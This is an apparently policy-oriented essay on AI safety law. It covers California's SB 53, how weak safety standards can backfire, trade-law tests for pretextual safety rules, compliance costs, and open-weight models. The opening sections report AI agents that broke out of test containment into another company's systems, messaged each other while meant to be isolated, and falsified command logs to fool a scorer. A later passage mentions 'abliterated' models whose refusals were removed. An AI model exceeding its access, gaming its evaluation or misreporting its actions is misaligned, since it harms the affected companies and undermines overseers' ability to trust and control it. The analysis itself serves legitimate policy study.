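Reporting an accident to the government may help prevent the next one. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, presents SB 53 as a response to a dilemma. Policymakers who act early may lock in bad rules, while those who wait may leave the public exposed, so the law makes companies produce evidence on which to base later rules. It addresses one step on the route to catastrophe, the government's ignorance, and it is working if officials learn of serious incidents.

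By that standard SB 53 failed in July. California said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under the law, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. The law also covers cases in which a model deceives its developer to subvert safety controls. METR found that some agents had falsified parts of the record of their own commands, but they were trying to fool a test's scorer.

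Before passing the bill, lawmakers had amended it to limit some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm, according to the California Assembly analysis. This spares officials many trivial reports, but it also excludes near misses, which are the evidence a government most needs to act before people die. The public learned about this incident because Hugging Face and OpenAI both chose to disclose it. *Trust but Verify* recommends that California ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. A simple first step would be a reporting threshold that covers unauthorised access to another company's systems.

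### Did the proposed remedies fit the accident?

In September the leading companies and several senators responded to the year's incidents with proposals for federal law. A post on the blog AI Central objected that the proposals did not address the cause. It quoted Dan Guido, of the security firm Trail of Bits, who called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". The post considered a Senate bill that would impose a duty of care on developers, Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's plan for testing standards, audits and incident reports. It argued that none of them dealt with the design of isolated test environments, the repair of software flaws or the rules for running dangerous tests, and concluded that preventing the next such failure was not their main purpose.

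The objection applies the pathway test well, but it overlooks a proposal OpenAI made in August. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that the company had asked California to amend SB 53 to require companies to monitor advanced models during training and evaluation. OpenAI also wanted stronger protection against models that circumvent internal security controls. These requests closely match the failures of July. Complying with them would also burden OpenAI less than it might have before the incident, because the company had already begun to make such changes.

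Broad duties can also cover engineering practices they don't mention. A developer that owes the public reasonable care may have to contain its experiments properly, and an evaluator working inside OpenAI in late May might have asked why agents that were supposed to be isolated were writing to one another. Legislators also have good reason to keep test environment designs out of statutes, because the designs would soon be out of date. But this reply to AI Central's criticism holds only if the bill makes someone responsible for turning the general duty into specific requirements.

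The criticism can't establish motive. Some of the proposals may target other harms, such as biological attack, and may work against those even if they do nothing about escaped agents. A poor fit between a rule and its stated purpose can result from haste, although courts sometimes treat it as evidence that the stated purpose isn't the real one.

Containment failures were only part of the cause. OpenAI traced the agents' behaviour partly to training that had reinforced cheating, and its models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93 per cent came from those 198. Removing impossible tasks and rewarding agents for stopping when they are stuck might therefore keep some agents from trying to escape. METR wants independent researchers to investigate such incidents and assess whether the developer's planned countermeasures would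 reliably address the root causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. If a law gave investigators this task, people with access to the evidence would judge whether a measure would interrupt a route to catastrophe.

### How a safety standard can make a product less safe

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to show how a rule could make matters worse, rather than just have no effect. In the model, a builder creates a general-purpose AI system and an adapter turns it into a product for a particular use. A regulator first sets a minimum level of safety for the builder, the adapter or both. The two firms then agree how to share revenue, the builder chooses how much to invest in safety, and the adapter decides how much to add. Either firm can also walk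 away, in which case both earn nothing.

In the simplest version, safety is a single number. Let *b* be the level the builder reaches and *s* the level of the finished product. Revenue is *r* times *s*, the builder's share of it is *d*, and each firm's cost grows with the square of the safety it adds:

- builder's profit = *d* × *r* × *s* − *c*₀ × *b*²
- adapter's profit = (1 − *d*) × *r* × *s* − *c*₁ × (*s* − *b*)²

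Suppose *r* and both cost factors, *c*₀ and *c*₁, are 1, and the firms share revenue equally. With no regulation, each firm adds 0.25 to the product's safety level, because beyond that point extra safety costs it more than its half of the extra revenue. The finished product therefore has a safety level of 0.5.

Now suppose the regulator requires the adapter's product to reach 0.4, a level it already exceeds. The builder can now spend nothing on safety, knowing that the adapter must reach 0.4 alone or leave the market. The adapter earns 0.2 in revenue and spends 0.16, so it stays. The builder gives up some revenue but saves its whole safety budget, and comes out slightly ahead. The finished product is less safe than without the rule.

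| Rule | Builder's safety level | Finished product's safety level | Builder's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Adapter must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Builder must reach 0.5 and adapter 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Setting standards for both firms at the levels in the last row doubles the safety of the product and leaves both firms richer. Each firm gains when the other invests more in safety, but without a rule neither can rely on the other to do it. Once the builder has paid for extra safety, the adapter earns more by cutting back on its own. The standards work like a contract that neither firm can break. Companies can therefore want regulation for commercial reasons that involve no harm to rivals or the public.

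Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this version of the model, as long as the firms share revenue, there is always a standard on the adapter alone that backfires by requiring less safety than the product would have reached anyway. A standard at or above that level cannot backfire. They also prove that a suitable small increase over the unregulated levels, imposed on both firms, always makes the product safer and leaves both firms better off. Simulations in which firms also invest in performance produced both effects.

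These results depend on strong assumptions. One is that revenue rises with safety, which requires customers to notice safety and pay for it. That is plausible for a medical chatbot that makes fewer mistakes, but most victims of an engineered pandemic would never have bought the product. The results also depend on strict enforcement and on treating safety as one quantity that either firm can supply. Although an adapter can filter a chatbot's answers, it can't improve the security of the builder's laboratory. The proofs show that a weak standard can backfire under these conditions, but nobody has shown how often this happens in real markets.

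The model doesn't cover the July incident, because no adapter was involved, but the question of where a rule applies is still relevant. When a bill regulates only the companies that deploy AI products, an observer should check whether it gives the developer a reason to do less, and whether it requires more than companies already do.

### Rewarding the appearance of safety

A company can also meet a requirement with a technology that looks protective and has another use. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes two ways this happens, borrowing the distinction from the legal scholar Tim Wu. Some technologies help a company avoid existing law. End-to-end encryption, for example, keeps messages private, and it also saves the company the expense of answering official requests for messages it cannot read. Other technologies give a company an argument against a proposed law. Google told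 European officials that developers should prioritize privacy-enhancing technologies, and that doing so would make it hard to give regulators the direct access to datasets that a draft of the AI Act required.

Other technologies help to shape laws that do not exist yet, and Yew and Judge include AI evaluations among them. In 2024 Amodei argued that California should not legislate too prescriptively too early, because the science of evaluation was so young. Yew and Judge think such arguments steer governments towards voluntary commitments and make the industry the authority on its own safety. They do not claim that the technologies fail to protect anyone. Encryption does protect privacy, and Amodei's point about immature tests was reasonable, whatever other effects it had.

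Their concern also applies to SB 53, since a law that gathers evidence can become an excuse to put off stricter rules. Yew and Judge cite research by Casper and colleagues that compares some calls for "evidence-based" AI policy to the tobacco industry's delaying tactics. A legislature could guard against this by stating in advance what evidence would lead to what further requirement. Without that commitment, it is hard to tell whether the legislature is waiting for evidence or stalling.

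Evaluations can also measure the wrong thing. In 2024 Ren and colleagues used "safetywashing" to mean presenting gains in general capability as progress in safety, and found that scores on many safety benchmarks rose with models' general capability. For instance, a more capable model may answer factual questions more accurately and so score better on a test of truthfulness without being more honest. If a law required high scores on such a benchmark, companies could comply by building more powerful models, which might increase the risk the law was meant to reduce.

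A better test holds the model fixed and changes the safeguard. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise the infrastructure around it while working on ExploitGym. Adding the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT could cut the rate by a factor of more than 100. Greater general capability cannot explain the drop, because the model was the same. But OpenAI designed the test and reported the result itself, and the test covers a kind of failure the company already knew about.

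## How do courts and trade tribunals detect a false safety reason?

A rule can help prevent a catastrophe and still favour a particular industry. Trade tribunals and American courts have judged similar disputes for decades. Typically, a government says that its law protects health or safety, and an outside seller complains that it protects local business. Judges can rarely establish why a legislature acted, since its members may have had many different reasons, so they mostly examine what the law does. They look at what it covers, what it exempts, and whether its stated purpose explains the difference.

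### Brazil's old tyres

The World Trade Organization (WTO) administers treaties that limit how its members treat one another's exports. The main one for goods is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which forbids most import bans. Its Article XX makes exceptions, including for measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health".

Brazil relied on that exception to defend a ban on imported retreaded tyres, which are worn tyres with a new tread. They wear out sooner than new ones, and heaps of waste tyres catch fire and breed mosquitoes that carry disease. The European Communities complained. In 2007 the WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals from the panels that first rule on disputes, tested the ban in four steps:

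1. The measure must pursue an aim that the treaty permits. Each member decides for itself how much protection it wants.
2. The measure must contribute to the aim. If it restricts trade as severely as an import ban does, the contribution has to be material. A government can show this by sound reasoning as well as by figures.
3. No reasonably available alternative may protect people as well while restricting trade less. The complaining country has to name the alternative. The defending country can answer that it would protect people less, cost far too much or be technically too difficult.
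4. The government must not apply the measure as "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination" between countries in the same situation, or as a "disguised restriction on international trade".

The third step is informative because a government that wants only safety has little reason to refuse an equally safe rule that burdens foreigners less.

Brazil passed the first three steps. The Appellate Body accepted that the ban would reduce waste because drivers would switch to new tyres or to retreads made from tyres already in Brazil. It accepted this even though nobody had estimated the size of the reduction. The Europeans suggested landfill, incineration and recycling instead. The Appellate Body agreed with the panel that these methods either carried their own risks or were too expensive to dispose of more than a limited number of tyres.

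The ban failed at the fourth step because Brazil exempted some retreads from its partners in the South American trade bloc MERCOSUR. Brazil had introduced the exemption after a MERCOSUR tribunal ruled against the ban in a case that Uruguay had brought. The panel had accepted the exemption because it followed a binding ruling and few tyres had come in under it. The Appellate Body disagreed, because a retread from Uruguay becomes the same waste as one from Europe, and obeying a regional tribunal has nothing to do with preventing fires or disease. It therefore found the discrimination arbitrary or unjustifiable, regardless of how little the exemption undermined the ban. It objected on the same grounds to Brazilian court orders that let local companies import used tyres for retreading.

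The case against Brazil's ban on imported retreaded tyres did not require proof that Brazil was lying about its reason. On appeal, the Europeans did not dispute that Brazil had adopted the ban to protect health, and the Appellate Body made no finding of its own that the ban was a disguised restriction. *The Brazilian Tyres Case: Trade Supersedes Health* (Lavranos, 2009) says the Appellate Body showed "remarkably little deference" to the MERCOSUR tribunal. However, the Appellate Body had noted that Brazil could have raised a health defence before that tribunal and chose not to. Brazil told other members in January 2008 that it intended to comply with the ruling, according to *Measures Affecting Imports of Retreaded Tyres*, a summary by the Office of the US Trade Representative.

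### Cloves and menthol

The United States lost a similar dispute under a different treaty. The 2009 tobacco law that Philip Morris supported banned cigarettes with flavours such as clove but exempted menthol. Indonesia complained under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which covers product standards. Article 2.1 requires a member to treat imports no less favourably than similar domestic products, but a regulation may still hurt imports if the harm stems entirely from a legitimate regulatory distinction.

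The WTO panel found that the ban restricted trade no more than necessary, as the American Society of International Law (ASIL, 2012) noted, so the question of necessity did not decide the case. The panel also declined to rule on the American defence under GATT's Article XX.

In 2012 the WTO's Appellate Body examined the "design, architecture, revealing structure, operation, and application" of the American ban on clove cigarettes, which exempted menthol. Almost all clove cigarettes imported in the three years before the ban came from Indonesia. Menthol cigarettes made up about 26 per cent of the American market, and three domestic brands dominated their sales. The law did not mention where cigarettes came from, but it mainly banned an Indonesian product and left an American one on sale. The stated aim was to reduce youth smoking, yet menthol, like clove, masks the harshness of tobacco and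 makes it easier for young people to start.

The United States gave two reasons for exempting menthol cigarettes from its ban. Banning them might leave the health system to treat millions of smokers in withdrawal, and might create a black market. The Appellate Body answered that menthol smokers are addicted to nicotine, which they could still get from ordinary cigarettes. That argument addresses withdrawal better than smuggling, because some smokers might pay for illegal menthol cigarettes just for the taste. *The Cloves AB Report* (2012), a commentary on the ruling, concluded that the outcome was probably due mainly to scepticism about the distinction between clove and menthol.

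Third World Network, an advocacy group, quotes a passage in which the Appellate Body stressed that the United States could still ban clove cigarettes if it did so consistently with the treaty. In principle, Congress could have ended the discrimination by banning menthol cigarettes too or by allowing clove cigarettes again. Either change would have treated Indonesia fairly, but only a ban on menthol would have served the law's aim.

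### Maine's baitfish

American states face similar limits when they restrict trade with one another. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and the U.S. Supreme Court has long held that this also limits states' power to restrict that commerce. In *Maine v. Taylor* (1986) the Court described two standards. A state law that burdens interstate trade only incidentally is invalid if the burden is "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefits. If a law discriminates against outsiders, openly or in practice, the state must prove that it serves a legitimate local purpose and that no available non-discriminatory means would serve that purpose as well.

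A law with a good aim can fail the stricter test. The Court had earlier struck down a New Jersey law that banned other states' waste to save landfill space, because it burdened outsiders for no apparent reason except where they lived.

Maine prohibited imports of live baitfish, and Robert Taylor, a bait dealer, had 158,000 golden shiners delivered anyway. Three experts for the prosecution testified that baitfish from other states carried parasites uncommon among Maine's wild fish, and that shipments might contain other species that would upset the ecology of its lakes. Officials had no good way to inspect the shipments, because the fish were small and numerous and testing them for parasites killed them. Scientists could certify a shipment of salmon or trout by testing a sample, but had no accepted method for baitfish. Taylor's expert replied that the parasites were not a significant threat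 to wild fish, and that scientists had not developed a sampling method for baitfish because there was no need for one.

Some evidence suggested favouritism. Maine was apparently the only state with a total ban, and its wildlife department had written that local bait farming might develop "a lucrative export market". The Court still upheld the law by eight votes to one. It gave the remark little weight because the remark came from a three-sentence passage in a 2,000-word statement, written 22 years after the legislature passed the ban. Maine admitted salmon and trout because it could inspect them, so that exemption fit the law's purpose, unlike the exemption for menthol. The Court also held that an inspection method that did not yet exist was not an available alternative, though Maine might have to lift the ban if someone invented one.

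Maine did not have to prove that the parasites would do serious damage. The trial court had found substantial scientific uncertainty, and the Supreme Court agreed that the state could guard against "imperfectly understood environmental risks" even if they might turn out to be negligible. But the danger was more than conjecture, since an examination of Taylor's shipment had found two of the three types of parasite. Justice Stevens dissented, pointing out that golden shiners already thrived in Maine, where a local industry sold them.

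### When the government claims national security

Tribunals check much less when a government defends a measure on national security grounds. GATT's Article XXI lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances, including war or another emergency in international relations. The first WTO ruling to discuss this exception came in 2019, according to the case note *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*.

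Russia restricted road and rail freight crossing its territory from Ukraine to Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic. It required the freight to enter through Belarus and banned some goods unless they had special permission. In WTO's *Russia* (2019), the panel left some questions to Russia and decided others itself.

| Question | Who decided it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a war or other emergency in international relations? | The panel, on the evidence | Yes. The UN General Assembly had recognised an armed conflict, and several countries had imposed sanctions. |
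| Did Russia act during the emergency? | The panel | Yes. The emergency began in 2014, and the restrictions date from 2014 and 2016. |
| Which essential security interests were at stake? | Russia, in good faith | Russia pointed to the security of its border, which the panel called "minimally satisfactory". |
| Could the restrictions plausibly protect those interests? | The panel, leniently | Yes. They limited traffic from Ukraine, particularly across that border. |
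| Were the restrictions necessary? | Russia | The panel did not review this. |

Good faith required Russia not to relabel ordinary trade interests as security interests, and to describe its security interests clearly enough to show that they were real. The panel would expect more detail from a government whose emergency was further removed from armed conflict. A measure would fail the plausibility requirement only if it were so remote from the emergency that nobody could believe the government had adopted it for security. The panel did not consider whether Russia could have used a less restrictive measure.

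Only crude pretexts fail this standard. Ukraine argued that Russia was retaliating for Ukraine's trade agreement with the European Union, and the panel accepted that this was part of the explanation but still ruled for Russia. *Separating the Political from the Economic*, an economic analysis of the case, found that the restrictions had obvious economic motives and questioned whether they were plausible as security measures.

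The United States, a third party in the dispute, argued that the panel should not review Russia's claim because the words "which it considers" left the decision to each member. It also argued that the dispute was "non-justiciable" because no legal criteria existed for judging a member's view of its own security. The WTO panel replied that those words did not let members decide for themselves whether the circumstances listed in the treaty existed. It said the drafters had given members some latitude over their security interests but had listed the circumstances to prevent abuse. Otherwise, invoking the exception would be an "incantation" that protected any measure from scrutiny.

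The American objection has some practical merit, because a government may be unable to reveal the intelligence behind a measure. Russia, for example, described its emergency partly as a "hypothetical question" to avoid disclosing information. But a government with no good reason could also claim secrecy, and under the American approach nobody could distinguish it from a government that had one.

### Testing an invented AI licence

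Suppose a country requires a licence for any AI model that could give expert help with making a biological weapon. To get the licence, a developer must show that the model's safeguards resist misuse. The law exempts equally capable models hosted by a domestic cloud company, so a foreign competitor objects.

Preventing biological attack is a legitimate aim, and the licence acts on a real step towards one, when an attacker asks a model for help. But the exemption could cancel most of the benefit, because the attacker can choose an exempt model. In the Brazilian case, the WTO's Appellate Body assessed the ban's contribution as though the exemption did not exist. An observer concerned with catastrophe should count the exemption from the start, because one poorly guarded model may be all an attacker needs, while a few extra tyres add only a little waste.

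The competitor could propose an alternative, such as exempting any host, foreign or domestic, that screens its customers, keeps records and admits inspectors. This would restrict trade less and should protect people at least as well. The government might reply that it cannot inspect computers abroad. If that is true, its position is much like Maine's, and it has a reason to treat foreign hosts differently until there is a reliable way to inspect them.

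The government must also justify the exemption with a reason related to biological attack. Domestic companies' heavy investment or an earlier agreement promising them special treatment would not qualify. A better reason is that officials can inspect domestic data centres and order a model shut down, but the law would then have to give officials those powers and require inspections of the exempt companies. Otherwise, the government is exempting a domestic product that carries the same danger, as the United States did with menthol cigarettes.

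If the government called the licence a security measure, a panel following the Russian case would not consider alternatives, and the exemption might survive. But an observer who wants to know whether the licence reduces risk can still consider those alternatives.

The American test would apply if a state wrote the licence to favour its own cloud companies. It would not constrain Congress in the same way, because Congress can authorise states to discriminate against interstate trade.

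### What an observer lacks

In the Maine case, experts testified for both sides and a magistrate weighed their testimony. In the tyres case, the Europeans had a strong incentive to find a good alternative, and Brazil to find its faults. Someone reading an AI bill has to work out both sides' arguments alone, often without the test results that companies and governments keep private.

The hazards in these cases were also easier to study. Scientists could examine fish for parasites, and surveys showed what young people smoked. We have no comparable record of AI catastrophes, so it is especially hard to compare alternative policies. Brazil wanted to reduce the risk from waste tyres as far as possible, and the WTO let it choose that level of protection. A government that wants the lowest possible chance of an AI catastrophe could reject almost any milder rule as less protective, and critics would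 have little data to refute it with. They can still ask the government to explain how the milder rule would fail, and whether the models the government exempts would fail in the same way.

Trade law and the Commerce Clause also mainly protect sellers from another country or state. So a $50 million licence fee charged equally to everyone might pass the tests for discrimination and still drive every small company out of the market.

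## Who bears the cost, and who is exempt?

A rule that charges every company the same amount burdens small companies most. Suppose a law requires each AI developer to buy an outside audit for $2 million a year. The audit costs 0.4 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 20 per cent for one that earns $10 million. If both normally keep a tenth of their revenue as profit, the large company's profit falls from $50 million to $48 million, while the small company goes from a $1 million profit to a $1 million loss.

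The large company may even profit from the rule. If half of each extra dollar of sales is profit, it needs $4 million in new sales to pay for the audit, an increase of 0.8 per cent. It could win those sales from a rival that closes, or keep customers that a startup would have taken. A company can therefore have a commercial reason to support a rule that costs it money. This holds even if the audit is worthless, because it would shut out the same companies as a useful audit at the same price.

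Some costs grow with the business. A duty to test each new model costs more for a company that releases ten models a year than for one that releases one. An observer should therefore check whether the cost of each duty in a bill depends on the company's size.

A bill can also shift the cost to someone else. One expert told Wei and colleagues about proposals to exempt the developers of general-purpose models from requirements and impose those requirements on the companies that deploy the models. Those companies have no control over how the developer trains a model or guards its weights.

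### What happened under European privacy law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), enforced since 25 May 2018, offers some evidence about fixed costs because it placed similar duties on companies of very different sizes.

In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg recorded how more than 27,000 popular websites used outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics companies, before and after enforcement of the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, began. A week after enforcement began, the websites used 15 per cent fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They tended to keep the biggest ones, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17 per cent. The usual measure of concentration is the sum of the squares of the companies' market shares, which rises from 0.25 to 0.33 when four equal companies become three. Suppliers owned by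 Google and Facebook gained relative to the rest.

Both effects had faded overall by the end of 2018 but persisted among advertising suppliers. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 and found larger changes. It estimated that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and that the number of new ones fell by half.

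These studies rely heavily on comparing periods before and after the law, so other events in 2018 could explain part of what they found. Counting apps also gives a popular app the same weight as one that nobody opens. And the law was partly meant to reduce the number of companies receiving personal data, so some of the concentration may have been a side effect of more privacy.

The GDPR relieves companies with fewer than 250 employees of some record-keeping but does not generally exempt them. Its history is therefore a reasonable guide to what could go wrong with an AI law that covers companies of all sizes, but a much weaker guide to one that covers only companies with revenue above $500 million.

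### Drawing a line

If the invented audit law applied only above $500 million in revenue, the small company would save its $2 million and the large one would still pay. But a company just below the threshold would have a reason not to grow. At $499 million, an extra $2 million in sales would bring $1 million in profit and trigger a $2 million audit, so the company would need to reach $503 million to break even. Few growing companies would hold back for that, but if ten duties, each costing as much as the audit, began at the same threshold, the company would need to reach $539 million.

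A company might also try to stay below the revenue threshold by splitting into smaller ones. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) prevents the simplest version of this by combining the revenue of all companies under common control. But it counts revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a fast-growing company can spend months above the threshold before its extra duties begin.

A more serious problem is that a model's danger does not depend on its developer's revenue. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no product to sell yet could train one of the world's most capable models and still legally count as a small company. California's legislators partly acknowledged this in SB 53, which states that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that the state may then need further legislation.

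Measuring computing power has its own gaps. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later training by the same developer. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) named DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model, as an example of a frontier model. Training takes roughly six operations for each active parameter and each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for the model on which it built R1:

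6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about a thirtieth of the threshold, and the extra training that produced R1 almost certainly did not bring the total up to it. The law would not have covered a model that the committee itself considered at the frontier.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. This would prevent a company from escaping its duties by training one model more efficiently. If a law measured size by spending on AI research rather than by revenue, it would also cover a well-funded laboratory with no product. It would still miss a small group that found a cheap way to build something dangerous.

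Thresholds therefore need revision. An earlier version of SB 53 let California's attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Lawmakers removed that power while trying to satisfy opponents, according to the committee. The state's Department of Technology must now recommend changes each year, starting by 1 January 2027, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them. This protects companies from an official who might extend the law too far, but an outdated threshold stays in force until lawmakers act.

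A measure that exempts small companies can still harm competition. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* describes how Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, proposed trade associations during the Depression that would keep prices high. His plan applied only to companies with at least 50 employees. Large companies can fix prices among themselves even when small ones are exempt, so an observer has to check what a measure allows the covered companies to do together, as well as which companies it covers.

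### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced AI. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls the laws "substantially harmonized" and argues that they amount to a national standard in practice, because the leading developers operate in all three states. New York harmonized its law, the RAISE Act, by amending it before it took effect.

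| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Main duties of large developers | Publish and follow a safety framework, summarise risk assessments | Similar, plus a disclosure statement and payments towards oversight | Similar to New York's, plus a yearly independent audit |
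| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

New York's final law also exempts academic research and dropped an earlier requirement for outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The research exemption probably reduces safety little for now because hardly any university can afford to train a model of this size, though such a model could be as dangerous as a company's. Illinois is the only one of the three to require yearly audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the text prepared before the final vote, gives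 a company 90 days after it first qualifies as large before the audit requirement applies.

The laws apply to mostly the same companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all earn far more than $500 million and almost certainly train models above the computing threshold. Illinois will publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements, so outsiders can check which companies accept that the law covers them.

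Smaller companies that train models above the computing threshold have lighter duties. In California they must publish a basic report on each new model, report critical incidents and not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. But SB 53's fines apply only to large developers, and so do the main fines in the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*. A smaller company that hides a critical incident therefore breaks the law without risking those fines. This exemption saves startups very little money, because reporting an incident is cheap, and it weakens a duty that matters for safety whatever the company's size.

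The fines are small for large companies. California's maximum is $1 million, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. That is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.002 per cent for one that earns $50 billion. If an audit in Illinois cost $2 million, a company that skipped its first one would be fined at most $1 million and save at least $1 million. The fine for later violations is higher, so doing the next audit would be cheaper than skipping it. Concern for its reputation may also deter a company, but a legislature that wants fines to deter the largest companies could set them as a percentage of revenue.

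Illinois requires each large developer to pay a "pro rata share" of the cost of administering the law. The act doesn't specify whether the shares are equal or based on size. If five companies split a $10 million budget equally, each would pay $2 million, and the smallest company would pay the largest percentage of its revenue.

Anthropic supported SB 53 and has to obey it, and OpenAI would have to obey the stricter rules that it asked California for in August. Two business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill. Some of the industry's largest companies spent millions on a late campaign against it, according to Industry Insider's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill*. The law is unlikely to be a device for keeping startups out, because it exempts companies below $500 million from its costliest duties and several of the largest companies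 paid to defeat it.

A safety rule that binds large companies could still favour those that already published safety frameworks, as Anthropic did, over large rivals that did not. When a company supports a rule that binds it, the useful comparison is between the costs the rule adds for that company and those it adds for its rivals.

### Are safety rules unusually easy to capture?

The philosopher Thomas Metcalf argued in 2025 that AI safety regulation is especially prone to capture. Dickinson reaches a similar conclusion in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) about laws written for new technologies. A large technology company may gain or lose millions of dollars from one clause, while each member of the public has too little at stake to study it. Lawmakers also have to guess how a technology will develop, and they know less about it than the companies do. Dickinson expects the resulting laws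 to entrench incumbents and would rather have courts apply old, general rules on harm, fraud and contract to new cases.

These critics' worry applies to SB 53, which requires large developers to explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices" into their safety frameworks. Leading companies can shape that consensus, and might make it too weak, or too expensive for newcomers to follow. Dickinson's alternative has its own weakness in dealing with catastrophes, because courts usually act after the harm, when the company responsible may be unable to pay for it.

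The economist in Wei and colleagues' study responded to the fear that rules would shut out competitors by saying that the cost of training already does. A rough calculation supports this. If an AI chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million, before salaries, data and failed experiments. A $2 million audit would add 1.4 per cent, which probably wouldn't stop anyone who could already fund the training run.

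The kind of regulatory capture to expect also depends on how many newcomers could enter the market. If few could enter anyway, incumbents gain little from another barrier and have more to gain from weaker rules.

How much an audit adds to a company's costs depends on who is covered and on the price of computing. A company that adapts an existing model for hospitals may spend only $500,000 on training, and a $2 million audit would bring the total to five times that amount. If computing becomes ten times cheaper, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $14 million, and the audit would add 14 per cent. Many more companies would then cross the computing threshold, and only the revenue threshold would exempt them from the audit.

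### Models that anyone can download

The sharpest dispute over exemptions concerns open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. They compete directly with the closed models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to. The American Conservative raises the possibility that open models are the real target of the regulation Amodei proposes, though it acknowledges that he didn't mention them.

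Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned American policymakers about powerful Chinese open-weight models, which undercut their prices. Kristy Loke, an AI governance researcher at King's College London, called the timing of the companies' request for a slower pace "very suspicious", although she believes they have real safety concerns as well as commercial ones. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, also thinks many of the concerns are genuine, but warns against letting the companies form a "safety cartel".

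The safety case against open weights rests on two facts that would be true even if no company profited from them: a developer cannot recall a model once people have copied it, and users can remove its safeguards. People can already download many "abliterated" models, which have been modified to remove their tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics at the University of Staffordshire, told Tom's Hardware that this lets a model answer questions it would otherwise have refused, but does not make it more capable. Supporters of open models reply that removing safeguards helps security researchers understand how AI behaves. Flick found this argument plausible but was not persuaded that the benefit outweighs the harm.

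Open models can also help defenders. According to The American Conservative, Hugging Face used an open model called GLM to analyse the July break-in because the safeguards on Anthropic's models blocked the work. A ban on capable open models would have removed that option.

How much a restriction could achieve depends partly on how far open models trail closed ones. In September 2026 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, estimated that open models were a little more than four months behind the best closed American ones, according to Tom's Hardware. Epoch AI, a research group, had put the average lag at about three months in October 2025. The two estimates may rest on different tests and models, so they don't show that the gap has widened. By either estimate, an open model may have a dangerous ability within months of a closed model acquiring it.

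Safeguards on closed models therefore give defenders only a short time to repair software or prepare for an attack. When open models soon catch up with closed ones, they are a more urgent danger and also stronger competitors, so closed-model companies have both a better safety argument against them and a stronger commercial reason to make it. Many of the leading open models are Chinese. If a law stopped only American companies from releasing weights, criminals could still download the Chinese models, and American closed-model companies would have fewer domestic rivals.

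The details of a rule can show whether it addresses the danger or the competition.

| Feature | In a rule based on risk | In a rule that protects closed models |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A dangerous ability found by testing | Any release of weights, or the developer's nationality |
| How it treats closed models | They face the same test, including for theft and bypassed safeguards | They are exempt |
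| What it compares a release with | Models that people can already download | A world with no open models |
| How an open developer can comply | By showing that the model stays below the danger level even with its safeguards stripped | It cannot, because the rule demands controls that only a company hosting the model can operate |

By these standards SB 53 does not target open models. It defines deployment to include letting others copy or modify a model, so a developer that releases weights has to publish the same kind of report as one that sells access. Its provision on guarding weights covers only unreleased weights. But the law also does nothing to stop a developer from releasing the weights of a model that would be dangerous without its safeguards.

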